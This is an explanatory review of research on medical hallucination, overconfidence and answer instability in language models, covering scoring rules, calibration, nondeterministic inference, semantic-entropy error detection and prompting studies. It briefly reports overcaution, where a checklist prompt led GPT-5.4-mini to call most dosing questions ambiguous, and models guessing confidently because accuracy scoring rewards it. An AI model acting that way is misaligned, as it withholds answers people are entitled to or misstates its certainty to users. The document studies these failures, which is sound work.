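Accuracy scores can favour the less reliable of two models. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on general subjects. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini was therefore more accurate, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 3 and an unanswered question scored 0, o4-mini would average −2.10 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.46, both lower than the 0 a model would get by always abstaining.

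When told in the question that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini under ordinary marking, which shows that developers can resist the incentive to reward guessing.

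In February 2026 the researchers tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the marking rule was stated in the question, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

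However, stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough, because they were overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

These experiments show that accuracy scores discourage at least one useful safeguard. But nobody trained a model under the new marking rules, so whether they would reduce hallucination is untested. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that marking answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers. That omission matters in medicine, where "probably, but check with a pharmacist if you take warfarin" may be the best reply.

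*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for an explanation in the mechanism inside the model that leads it to commit to an answer instead of abstaining. Such an explanation could be compatible with the argument about incentives, since rewards during training may shape this mechanism.

### Rare diseases, new drugs and old guidelines

Many medical facts seldom appear in text. The maximum dose of ibuprofen is on many packets and web pages, but the dose of a treatment for a disease with a few hundred known patients may appear only in the drug's label and a couple of case reports. If regulators approved a drug after the developer collected the training text, its dose won't appear in that text. A model can still produce a plausible figure, because its training text contains the doses of many similar drugs.

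Changes to medical guidelines also cause errors. Websites and leaflets could repeat the older aspirin recommendation from 2016 until it changed in 2022, and many of those pages are probably still online. A model trained before the change can't contain the new advice. For one trained soon afterwards, the old advice may still be far more common in the training text. This makes the outdated answer probable, so the model is likely to give it confidently and repeat it if asked again.

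A penalty for wrong answers would do little to stop a model from confidently stating outdated knowledge, because the penalty encourages the model to abstain when its confidence is low. Supplying the current guideline with the question addresses the problem directly, if the system finds the right version and the model follows it rather than what it learned in training.

### Does a model's confidence show when it is wrong?

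Language models write a wrong dose as fluently as a right one, so readers can't rely on tone to spot a guess. Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't help much either, at least with older models. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 655 multiple-choice questions from specialist licensing exams and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions. For each question, the models divided 100% of their confidence among the four options.

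On average, the models reported 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

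Llama-3-70B had the largest gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers, at only 5.9 points, and Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong. Less accurate models tended to report higher confidence (a correlation of −0.40). GPT-4o, however, reported an average confidence of 63%, well below its accuracy.

These averages show why a threshold alone isn't enough to filter out errors, since it works only if confidence is clearly lower for wrong answers. If the models answered only when their confidence was above 75%, GPT-4's typical answer would pass whether it was right or wrong, and GPT-4o's typical answer would fail either way.

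All twelve models date from before 2025, so the exact figures are outdated. The four newer models in the SimpleQA test were still overconfident, though that test covers obscure general facts rather than medical ones. The confidence percentage a model writes when asked may also differ from the probabilities it computes internally. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that these internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after later training. The model may therefore contain some of the information needed to recognize a guess without including it in the answer.

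### Does more medical training help?

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* found that general-purpose models hallucinated less than models with extra medical training, which suggests that missing medical knowledge is not the main cause of hallucination. It tested seven general-purpose and four medically specialized models on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. The median share of answers without hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the specialized ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points). The reported test statistic implies that the general model scored higher in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. Google's MedGemma models, which are specialized, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

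The paper concludes that broad training and reasoning ability protect against hallucination better than narrow medical training. But specialized models are often much smaller than the leading general ones. MedGemma has at most 27 billion parameters, and in the textbook test described earlier, larger models hallucinated less. Extra training can also increase hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and others found in 2024 that training a finished model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after medical training to isolate the effect of that training.

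The evidence on reasoning is stronger because it compares each model with itself. Telling the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. The red-teaming paper found that reasoning models made more errors of several kinds, but it compared different models, so other differences between them could explain that result.

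Reasoning can help a model even without new information, as a non-medical example shows. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Which errors can a source repair?

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models*, physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed between 64% and 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to gaps in knowledge. This suggests a limit to grounding, since supplying missing facts can't by itself correct faulty reasoning.

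Suppose a woman says in her question that her stomach pain began on Monday and that she first took ibuprofen on Tuesday. An answer that attributes the pain to the ibuprofen gets the order of events wrong, even though the question includes the dates. Retrieving the drug's label wouldn't correct the mistake, and it might even make the wrong explanation look better supported, because the label lists stomach pain as a side effect.

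If the physicians classified the errors correctly, and supplying facts fixes only errors caused by missing knowledge, grounding could remove at most 28% to 36% of these remaining errors. That limit is uncertain because an audit of finished answers can show where the reasoning fails but not always why. For example, a model may lack the fact that an antidepressant usually takes weeks to work, and so attribute a first-day improvement to the drug. A physician could reasonably call this a failure of temporal reasoning, yet supplying the missing fact might fix it. A better test would be to give the model the relevant fact and ask again. If the error disappeared, missing knowledge probably contributed to it.

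The percentages also depend on the questions. The seven tasks included medical reasoning, but a question about a drug's daily limit mainly requires the model to recall a number. Missing or outdated facts probably cause a larger share of the errors on such questions.

Medical sources can also replace some of the model's reasoning. A guideline may state both that two drugs interact and that doctors shouldn't prescribe them together, which leaves less for the model to infer. Grounding could then prevent errors that the audit would classify as faulty reasoning.

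A model can still answer wrongly when it is given the right text. In the textbook test, the model that wrote the questions hallucinated even with the relevant paragraph supplied. Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can search, right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. A grounded system therefore also has to abstain when its sources don't settle the question.

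## How much does an answer change when the question is repeated or reworded?

Small language models often change their answers to medical exam questions when the same question is repeated or its format changes trivially. Larger models have given much more consistent answers when general-knowledge questions are repeated, but some still change their medical advice when a patient's tone changes. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, because their answers are easier to compare than written advice.

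### Where the variation comes from

Answers can vary for several unrelated reasons, and a tester has to control each in a different way.

| Source of variation | What changes | How to hold it fixed | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling | Which of several likely tokens the model draws | Set the temperature to 0 | Repeatability |
| Numerical differences | The last digits of the token scores | Use software that calculates in the same order every time | Repeatability |
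| Model updates | The model behind an unchanged product name | Request a fixed, dated version | Repeatability over weeks or months |
| Presentation | The wording, the order of the options or the patient's tone | Send identical text | Robustness to rewording |

Testers sometimes fix the "seed", the number that starts a program's random draws, so that sampling makes the same choices each time. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed controls only the randomness in sampling, so numerical differences remain.

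When a provider updates a model without announcing it, the change is hard to detect from outside. Someone who asks about ibuprofen in March and again in June may get different answers because the provider replaced the model in between. A study that runs all its repeats in one afternoon can't measure this kind of change.

A commercial service may also store and reuse answers, which would make its model look more repeatable than it is. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues tested only open-source models in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026) to avoid such hidden mechanisms.

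### Why answers differ even at a temperature of 0

Models often produce different text from the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where they always take the highest-scoring token and so should produce the same text each time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The model wrote 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

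All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, but each text continued from its own wording.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

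A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the service is. The software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, so a change in traffic can change the last digits of a token's score. This usually doesn't affect the text, but if the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

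These near-ties are rare, but a long answer has many places where one could occur. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), and in all of them the two highest scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing, which rules out other causes. At a rate of 0.19%, and if the changes were independent, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one changed token.

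When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. The fix slows the model down; in a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

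Answers can also change with the type and number of chips used to run the model. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at a temperature of 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. This variation disappeared when the computer stored numbers with more digits. The two reasoning models generally varied more than the other two, because they write long chains of text in which an early difference can grow.

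Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition changes because of the timing of calculations that a chip runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because a chip that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. Controlling the effect of batch size was enough to make the Feynman texts identical, which supports the lab's explanation that batch size causes the variation. Both agree that rounding is the underlying problem.

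Running the same model on a different computer can change many of its answers to medical questions. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested four small medical models on two computers, again at a temperature of 0, using 91 multiple-choice questions about hormone disorders in children. Depending on the model, the answers from the two computers matched on only 45% to 75% of the questions, although accuracy changed by at most 4.4 percentage points. The paper attributes the differences to a new version of the chip maker's software, but the second computer also had a different chip, so either could be responsible.

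### How to measure agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match. Suppose a model answers the ibuprofen question ten times and gives 1,200 mg seven times, 2,400 mg twice and 3,200 mg once. Ten answers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The seven answers of 1,200 mg make 21 matching pairs, the two answers of 2,400 mg make one, and the single answer of 3,200 mg makes none. So 22 of the 45 pairs agree, or 49%.

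In general, if N answers fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on:

pairwise agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

How often pairs of runs agree is an estimate of the chance that two people who ask the same question get the same answer. Some papers instead report the share of runs that gave the most common answer, which is usually higher.

| How ten answers split | Share giving the most common answer | Pairwise agreement |
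|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 53% |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 49% |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 44% |

Some agreement happens by chance. On an exam question with five options, two random guesses match 20% of the time, so 20% agreement between pairs of answers is no evidence of consistency.

### When two different texts give the same answer

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so testers need a way to compare their meaning. Different wording is harmless if the reader would learn the same things and act the same way.

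A common method converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the lists for two texts are **a** and **b**, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The calculation is quick, but it compares whole texts, so changing a single number in an answer may hardly affect the score. Another method extracts the important details, such as the dose, and compares only those. A second model can also judge whether each answer implies the other.

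Two studies of exercise programmes used both embeddings and extracted details. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, asked three models to write programmes for four patients and two healthy adults, all fictional. Each model wrote 20 programmes per person at a temperature of 0.

| Model | Average similarity | Different texts out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 120 |
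| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.903 | 84 |

GPT-4.1 never wrote the same text twice, but its programmes were the most alike on average. Lee argues that Gemini's high score reflects duplicated text rather than consistent reasoning. Two identical programmes still give a patient the same advice, regardless of how the model produced them. A better reason to be cautious about Gemini's score is that identical texts score 1 and raise its average. Its other pairs must therefore average below 0.950, so they are less alike than GPT-4.1's.

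Claude Sonnet 4.6 had first extracted the programme from each output, so some differences between the texts could come from that step.

The companion study, Lee's *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same six people at a temperature of 1. Although the average similarity was 0.879 for a healthy man who wanted to build muscle, 14 of his 20 programmes prescribed moderate-intensity resistance training and 6 prescribed high intensity. Two men with the same profile would therefore get the same advice on how heavy their weights should be only 56% of the time. Claude classified the intensities, and its inconsistency may have added to the variation.

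### Repeating exam questions

Pinhanez and colleagues asked models medical exam questions from MedQA and general-knowledge questions, repeating each question ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. By that standard, most small models were consistent on 50% to 85% of questions, usually at a low temperature. The table gives the results on 1,273 MedQA questions for four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

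| Model | Consistent at T = 0.3 | Consistent at T = 1 | Consistent answers that were right at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 | 96% | 88% | 75% |
| BioMistral | 75% | 35% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 25% | 53% |
| MedAlpaca | 49% | 17% | 29% |

Consistency varied widely with both the model and the temperature. On average, the small models answered 64% of MedQA questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3 and 35% at a temperature of 1. BioMistral answered three-quarters of the questions consistently at the lower temperature, but about two-thirds of those answers were wrong.

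Three larger models, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters, were consistent on 96% to 99% of the general-knowledge questions at their best temperatures, compared with 53% to 79% for three small models. Even at a temperature of 1, the least consistent of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 87%. The researchers didn't test these models on MedQA, so their consistency on medical questions is unknown. They also warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions during training, which could make their answers look more stable.

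Harder medical cases can produce more consistent answers. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* compared questions from the US medical licensing exam with real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a programme for patients whose illnesses doctors could not identify. The models' responses varied less on the rare-disease cases, but neither of the paper's two measures of consistency was related to diagnostic accuracy.

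This result is surprising because models have less reliable knowledge of rare diseases and might be expected to guess more. The paper suggests that the complexity of a real case may limit the range of plausible responses. The first exercise study offers some support, since all three models were most consistent for a 70-year-old woman with knee arthritis and a history of falling, whose condition rules out many exercises. A detailed question may therefore get a more stable answer than a vague one, whether or not the answer is right.

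### Reordering and rewording exam questions

A model's accuracy can stay almost constant while many of its answers change. If shuffling the options on 1,000 questions makes 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right, the overall score is the same, but at least 200 answers have changed.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measure these hidden changes with a quantity they call ambiguity. It is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers:

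ambiguity = questions with more than one answer / all questions

Researchers tested models on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions designed to expose hallucination, and shuffled the order of the answer options. They recorded the option to which each model assigned the highest probability, without sampling any text, so random draws can't explain the changes in the answers.

| Model | Accuracy on Med-HALT | Ambiguity |
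|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 28.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Accuracy usually varied by only about half a percentage point between versions. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had nearly the same accuracy, but Llama 2 changed its answer on almost twice as many questions.

Ambiguity is a strict measure because one differing answer is enough to count against a question. It also tends to rise with the number of versions of each question. If a model has a 5% chance of departing from its usual answer on each version, independently of the others, it will do so at least once in ten versions on about 40% of questions.

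Ganesh and colleagues calculate self-consistency for each question, which is the share of answer pairs that match across versions of the prompt. They call an answer consistent if at least 80% of pairs match. With ten versions, that means at least nine matching answers, the same standard that Pinhanez and colleagues used for identical repeats. On Med-HALT, and on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, models typically had an accuracy of 25% to 30% but were consistently right on only 15% to 20% of questions.

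Models mostly repeated their TruthfulQA errors across prompts, but they gave many more unstable answers on Med-HALT. One explanation is that they learned the misconceptions in TruthfulQA from their training text but were guessing on many of the medical questions. In one Med-HALT case, a pregnant woman needs treatment for possible Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the options were reordered. The version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin.

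The 16 models in the study date from 2021 to 2024 and had low accuracy on Med-HALT. Current models would probably have lower ambiguity on these questions, because a more accurate model should change its answer less often when the options are reordered.

Minor changes to a prompt can change the answers small models give. When D'Amario and colleagues slightly changed the syntax of their prompt, the three most accurate models that answered both versions gave the same answer on 52% to 70% of questions. Removing the letters A to E from the options lowered the agreement to between 48% and 51%. The models' accuracy did not change significantly in either case.

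Moving the same models to another computer had about as much effect as changing the syntax.

| Model | Same answer after a change in syntax | Same answer on a different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetica-7B | 70% | 75% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 64% | 60% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 52% | 63% |

This suggests that the new syntax wasn't the main problem. If a model has no clear preference between two options, almost any disturbance can change which one it picks. Researchers who run each prompt once on one computer could easily mistake this general instability for sensitivity to wording.

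The order in which explanations were shown also affected which one HuatuoGPT chose. For each of the 59 questions it had answered wrongly under the original prompt, the researchers asked it to choose between its own explanation and an expert's correct one, in both orders. For 19 questions, it chose the expert's explanation in one order but not in the other.

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested larger changes in wording. In this study, as described earlier, Gemma 2 was often consistent but wrong. Each question had five versions: the original wording, formal language, plain language, one with an instruction to answer as a practising physician, and one with almost no instructions. On MedQA, Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five versions of 63.5% of questions, compared with 41% for Mistral 7B, 35% for Llama 3.2 and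 19.5% for Phi-3 Mini.

Phi-3 Mini's low consistency figure reflects invalid responses as well as switches between options. About a tenth of its responses contained no valid option within the ten-token limit, and the study counted these as a separate answer.

The paper's results on asking a model to play a physician are mixed, although it concludes that the role consistently reduces accuracy. Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 44.5% with the original wording to 26.5% in the physician role. Llama 3.2's accuracy on MedQA barely changed, from 47.5% to 47%, and its accuracy on questions about research abstracts rose from 59.5% to 65%. The effect of a phrase on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another.

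### How patients describe their symptoms

Patients usually describe their symptoms to a chatbot rather than give it a multiple-choice question with five options. Some sound more worried or use more colourful language than others with the same condition. The answer should change if a patient mentions a new symptom, but not just because she sounds more dramatic.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how models and physicians respond to reworded clinical cases. They used GPT-4o to make the language more colourful or uncertain, or to swap or remove the patient's gender, leaving out cases in which gender was medically relevant. Models and physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a resource such as a test or referral.

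On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the cases were rewritten in more colourful language, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points, but MedGemma-27B, the least accurate model on the original cases, never lost more than 3.6. The models already recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often led them to recommend it even more. A patient who writes vividly might therefore be more likely to get an appointment or a test she doesn't need.

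A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, which might change the right answer. To reduce this problem, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3 for MedGemma, but by 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the selection favors them because it excluded every case where their majority decision changed. The models' losses are still evidence that they are sensitive to style, though the effect is modest for GPT-4o, Llama and MedGemma.

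These figures also understate how often advice changed, because they are net changes in accuracy. If a rewrite corrects some decisions and makes others wrong, the two effects partly cancel out.

Patients also often tell chatbots what they already believe or what someone else has told them. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the prompt assertively stated another person's opinion. This goes beyond rewording, because the opinion adds information to the question. The paper recommends hedged language, so "Could it be a migraine?" would be safer than "My brother says it's definitely a migraine." That advice is hard to follow for patients who are sure of something false.

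### How far the results apply to newer models

There is little evidence on the newest models, especially for rewording. The tests of patients' tone used GPT-4o and open models released by mid-2025, and most of the exam studies used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Lee's repeat test includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 but covers only six cases. The bird flu study described earlier covers GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash but had only 15 base questions and relied on similarity scores.

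In older tests, larger models gave far more repeatable answers to general-knowledge questions than small ones did, which suggests that the best current models rarely change a multiple-choice answer by chance. But many current models reason at length before they answer, and in earlier maths tests by Yuan and colleagues, small numerical differences could grow more during long reasoning. Different reasoning can still lead to the same dose, so variation in the reasoning text alone doesn't show how stable the advice is.

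## Can disagreement between repeated answers reveal an error?

Repeating a question can expose an error if the model gives a different answer the next time, but not if it makes the same mistake again. A program can repeat the question automatically and withhold answers that vary too much. In tests on medical questions, this raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by 4 to 25 percentage points. The remaining errors included those the model repeated every time.

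### Turning disagreement into a number

The program asks the model the same question several times, often ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the program withholds the answer or flags it for a person to check.

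In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. For the ibuprofen question, "1,200 mg, taken with food" implies "1,200 mg", but "1,200 mg" doesn't imply "taken with food". A model that applies this rule strictly would therefore put the answers in separate groups, even though the dose is the same.

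If p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose again that ten answers split into seven of 1,200 mg, two of 2,400 mg and one of 3,200 mg. Then:

H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits

Ten answers that all differ would give the maximum entropy, 3.32 bits. If all ten answers are 2,400 mg, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 bits because log₂ 1 = 0. Ten correct answers of 1,200 mg also have an entropy of 0 bits. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so it can't be used to tell a stable error from a stable correct answer.

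*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) credits Kuhn and colleagues with the idea, in 2023, of measuring entropy over meanings. In the 2024 paper, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal developed it into a hallucination detector. Their main version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The simpler version above, discrete semantic entropy, only counts answers, so it also works with chatbots that return only text. It performed about as well as the main version.

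Long answers need an extra step, because two long texts nearly always differ somewhere. Farquhar and colleagues split a text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They put those questions to the original model several times and measured the entropy of the replies. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, in a test on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4.

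Researchers have since tried to make the method more sensitive and reduce the computation it needs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "semantic entropy probes", small programs that estimate the entropy from the model's internal state, so the model doesn't have to answer repeatedly. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also reword the question, which can expose an answer that depends on one phrasing. Their method beat earlier ones in tests on general-knowledge questions.

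### How well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the 2024 paper, across models from 2023 and five sets of questions, one of them biomedical.

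Semantic entropy did almost as well in obstetrics and gynaecology. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, gave GPT-4o more than 1,600 questions adapted from the membership exams of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The model got half of them right, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced this to 0.71, as one would expect if a low temperature hides other answers the model might have given.

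Three specialists then checked the answers to 105 of the questions. When all ten answers fell into one group, the answer was right about 90% of the time. When they fell into two groups, the answer from the larger group was right only 11% of the time. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.97 in this check, but the sample was small, so 0.76 is the safer estimate. The specialists found the program's grouping fully correct for only 30% of the questions, so the number of groups was informative even when the grouping was flawed.

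A filter can look more useful than it is if it mainly removes the hard questions. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions about medical images, asking each question 15 times. Withholding answers with high entropy, meaning that the repeated answers differed widely in meaning, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, with 334 questions still answered. GPT-4.1 still answered 499 questions, and its accuracy rose from 54.8%. The paper reports the new accuracy as 63.8%, but its results for the separate datasets work out to about 68.3%.

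Most of the questions that GPT-4o still answered after filtering were about basic features of an image, such as the type of scan or the organ. The filter let through only 40 of its answers to the 331 questions that asked it to identify an abnormality or make a diagnosis, and 18 of those 40 (45%) were right. That is better than its 26% accuracy on all 331, but more than half of the answers that passed the filter were still wrong.

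### Majority voting and careful prompts

A program that has collected ten answers to the same question could return the most common one instead of withholding an answer. This method, called majority voting, has usually made little difference in tests on medical questions.

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (August 2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, compared voting with other uses of repeated answers. They pre-registered the study, publicly recording their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on five medical datasets with 12 prompting techniques, ranging from asking for a direct answer to having the model verify its work in several passes. They ran each combination of model, dataset and technique with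 ten random seeds.

Voting over ten answers changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. A simple calculation suggests why the effect can be so small. If a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine runs raises its chance of being right to 73%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its chance to 27%. Voting makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be selected. If that answer is wrong about as often as it is right on questions where the model's answers vary, the gains and losses cancel out.

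The disagreement between answers, which voting discards, was more useful. The table shows how well it detected errors on four of the datasets and how much accuracy rose when the models answered only the half of the questions on which they were most consistent.

| Dataset | Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
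| BioASQ | Biomedical research questions | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Predicting where emergency patients go next | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Error detection worked best where wrong answers varied much more than right ones. On LongHealth, the agreement rate between repeated answers was 0.94 when the model was right and 0.77 when it was wrong. For the emergency patients, the rates were 0.83 and 0.79, which gave a detector little difference to use.

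Even the larger gains require discarding half the answers, and many of the rest are wrong. If a model were right on 70% of all questions, for example, a gain of 10.3 points would still leave about one in five of its remaining answers wrong.

The prompting techniques did not reliably improve accuracy either. In 176 comparisons with a baseline across the study's four primary models, a technique did significantly better 52 times and significantly worse 54 times. Techniques that asked for careful reasoning in a single pass raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while those that used several passes of verification lowered it by 1.5. The best technique raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

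This seems to contradict the finding in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models*, described earlier, that step-by-step reasoning usually reduced hallucinations. But that study included large commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted hallucinations rather than wrong answers, and used tasks that depended on medical reasoning. Extra reasoning may help less with finding a fact in a long record. The two studies' results also differ less for single-pass reasoning, the closest match to step-by-step prompting, than for prompting in general. Reasoning probably does help a capable model answer a question that requires several inferences. But for a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers, the pre-registered result is more relevant, and it gives little reason to rely on a prompt for safety.

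A prompt can also replace one kind of error with another. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about whether an adult could take a particular dose of ibuprofen or acetaminophen (paracetamol). The right answer was "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", the last mostly for questions that left out necessary information. When the prompt included a checklist of things to consider, such as earlier doses and elapsed time, all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses, but four became less accurate overall. GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving any prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, apparently because it called most of the questions ambiguous.

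### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is takes one request, instead of the ten or twenty needed to check whether its answers agree. In June 2026, Han, Shin and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, using 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Four models received the images and a short description of each patient, and gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Each model answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1.

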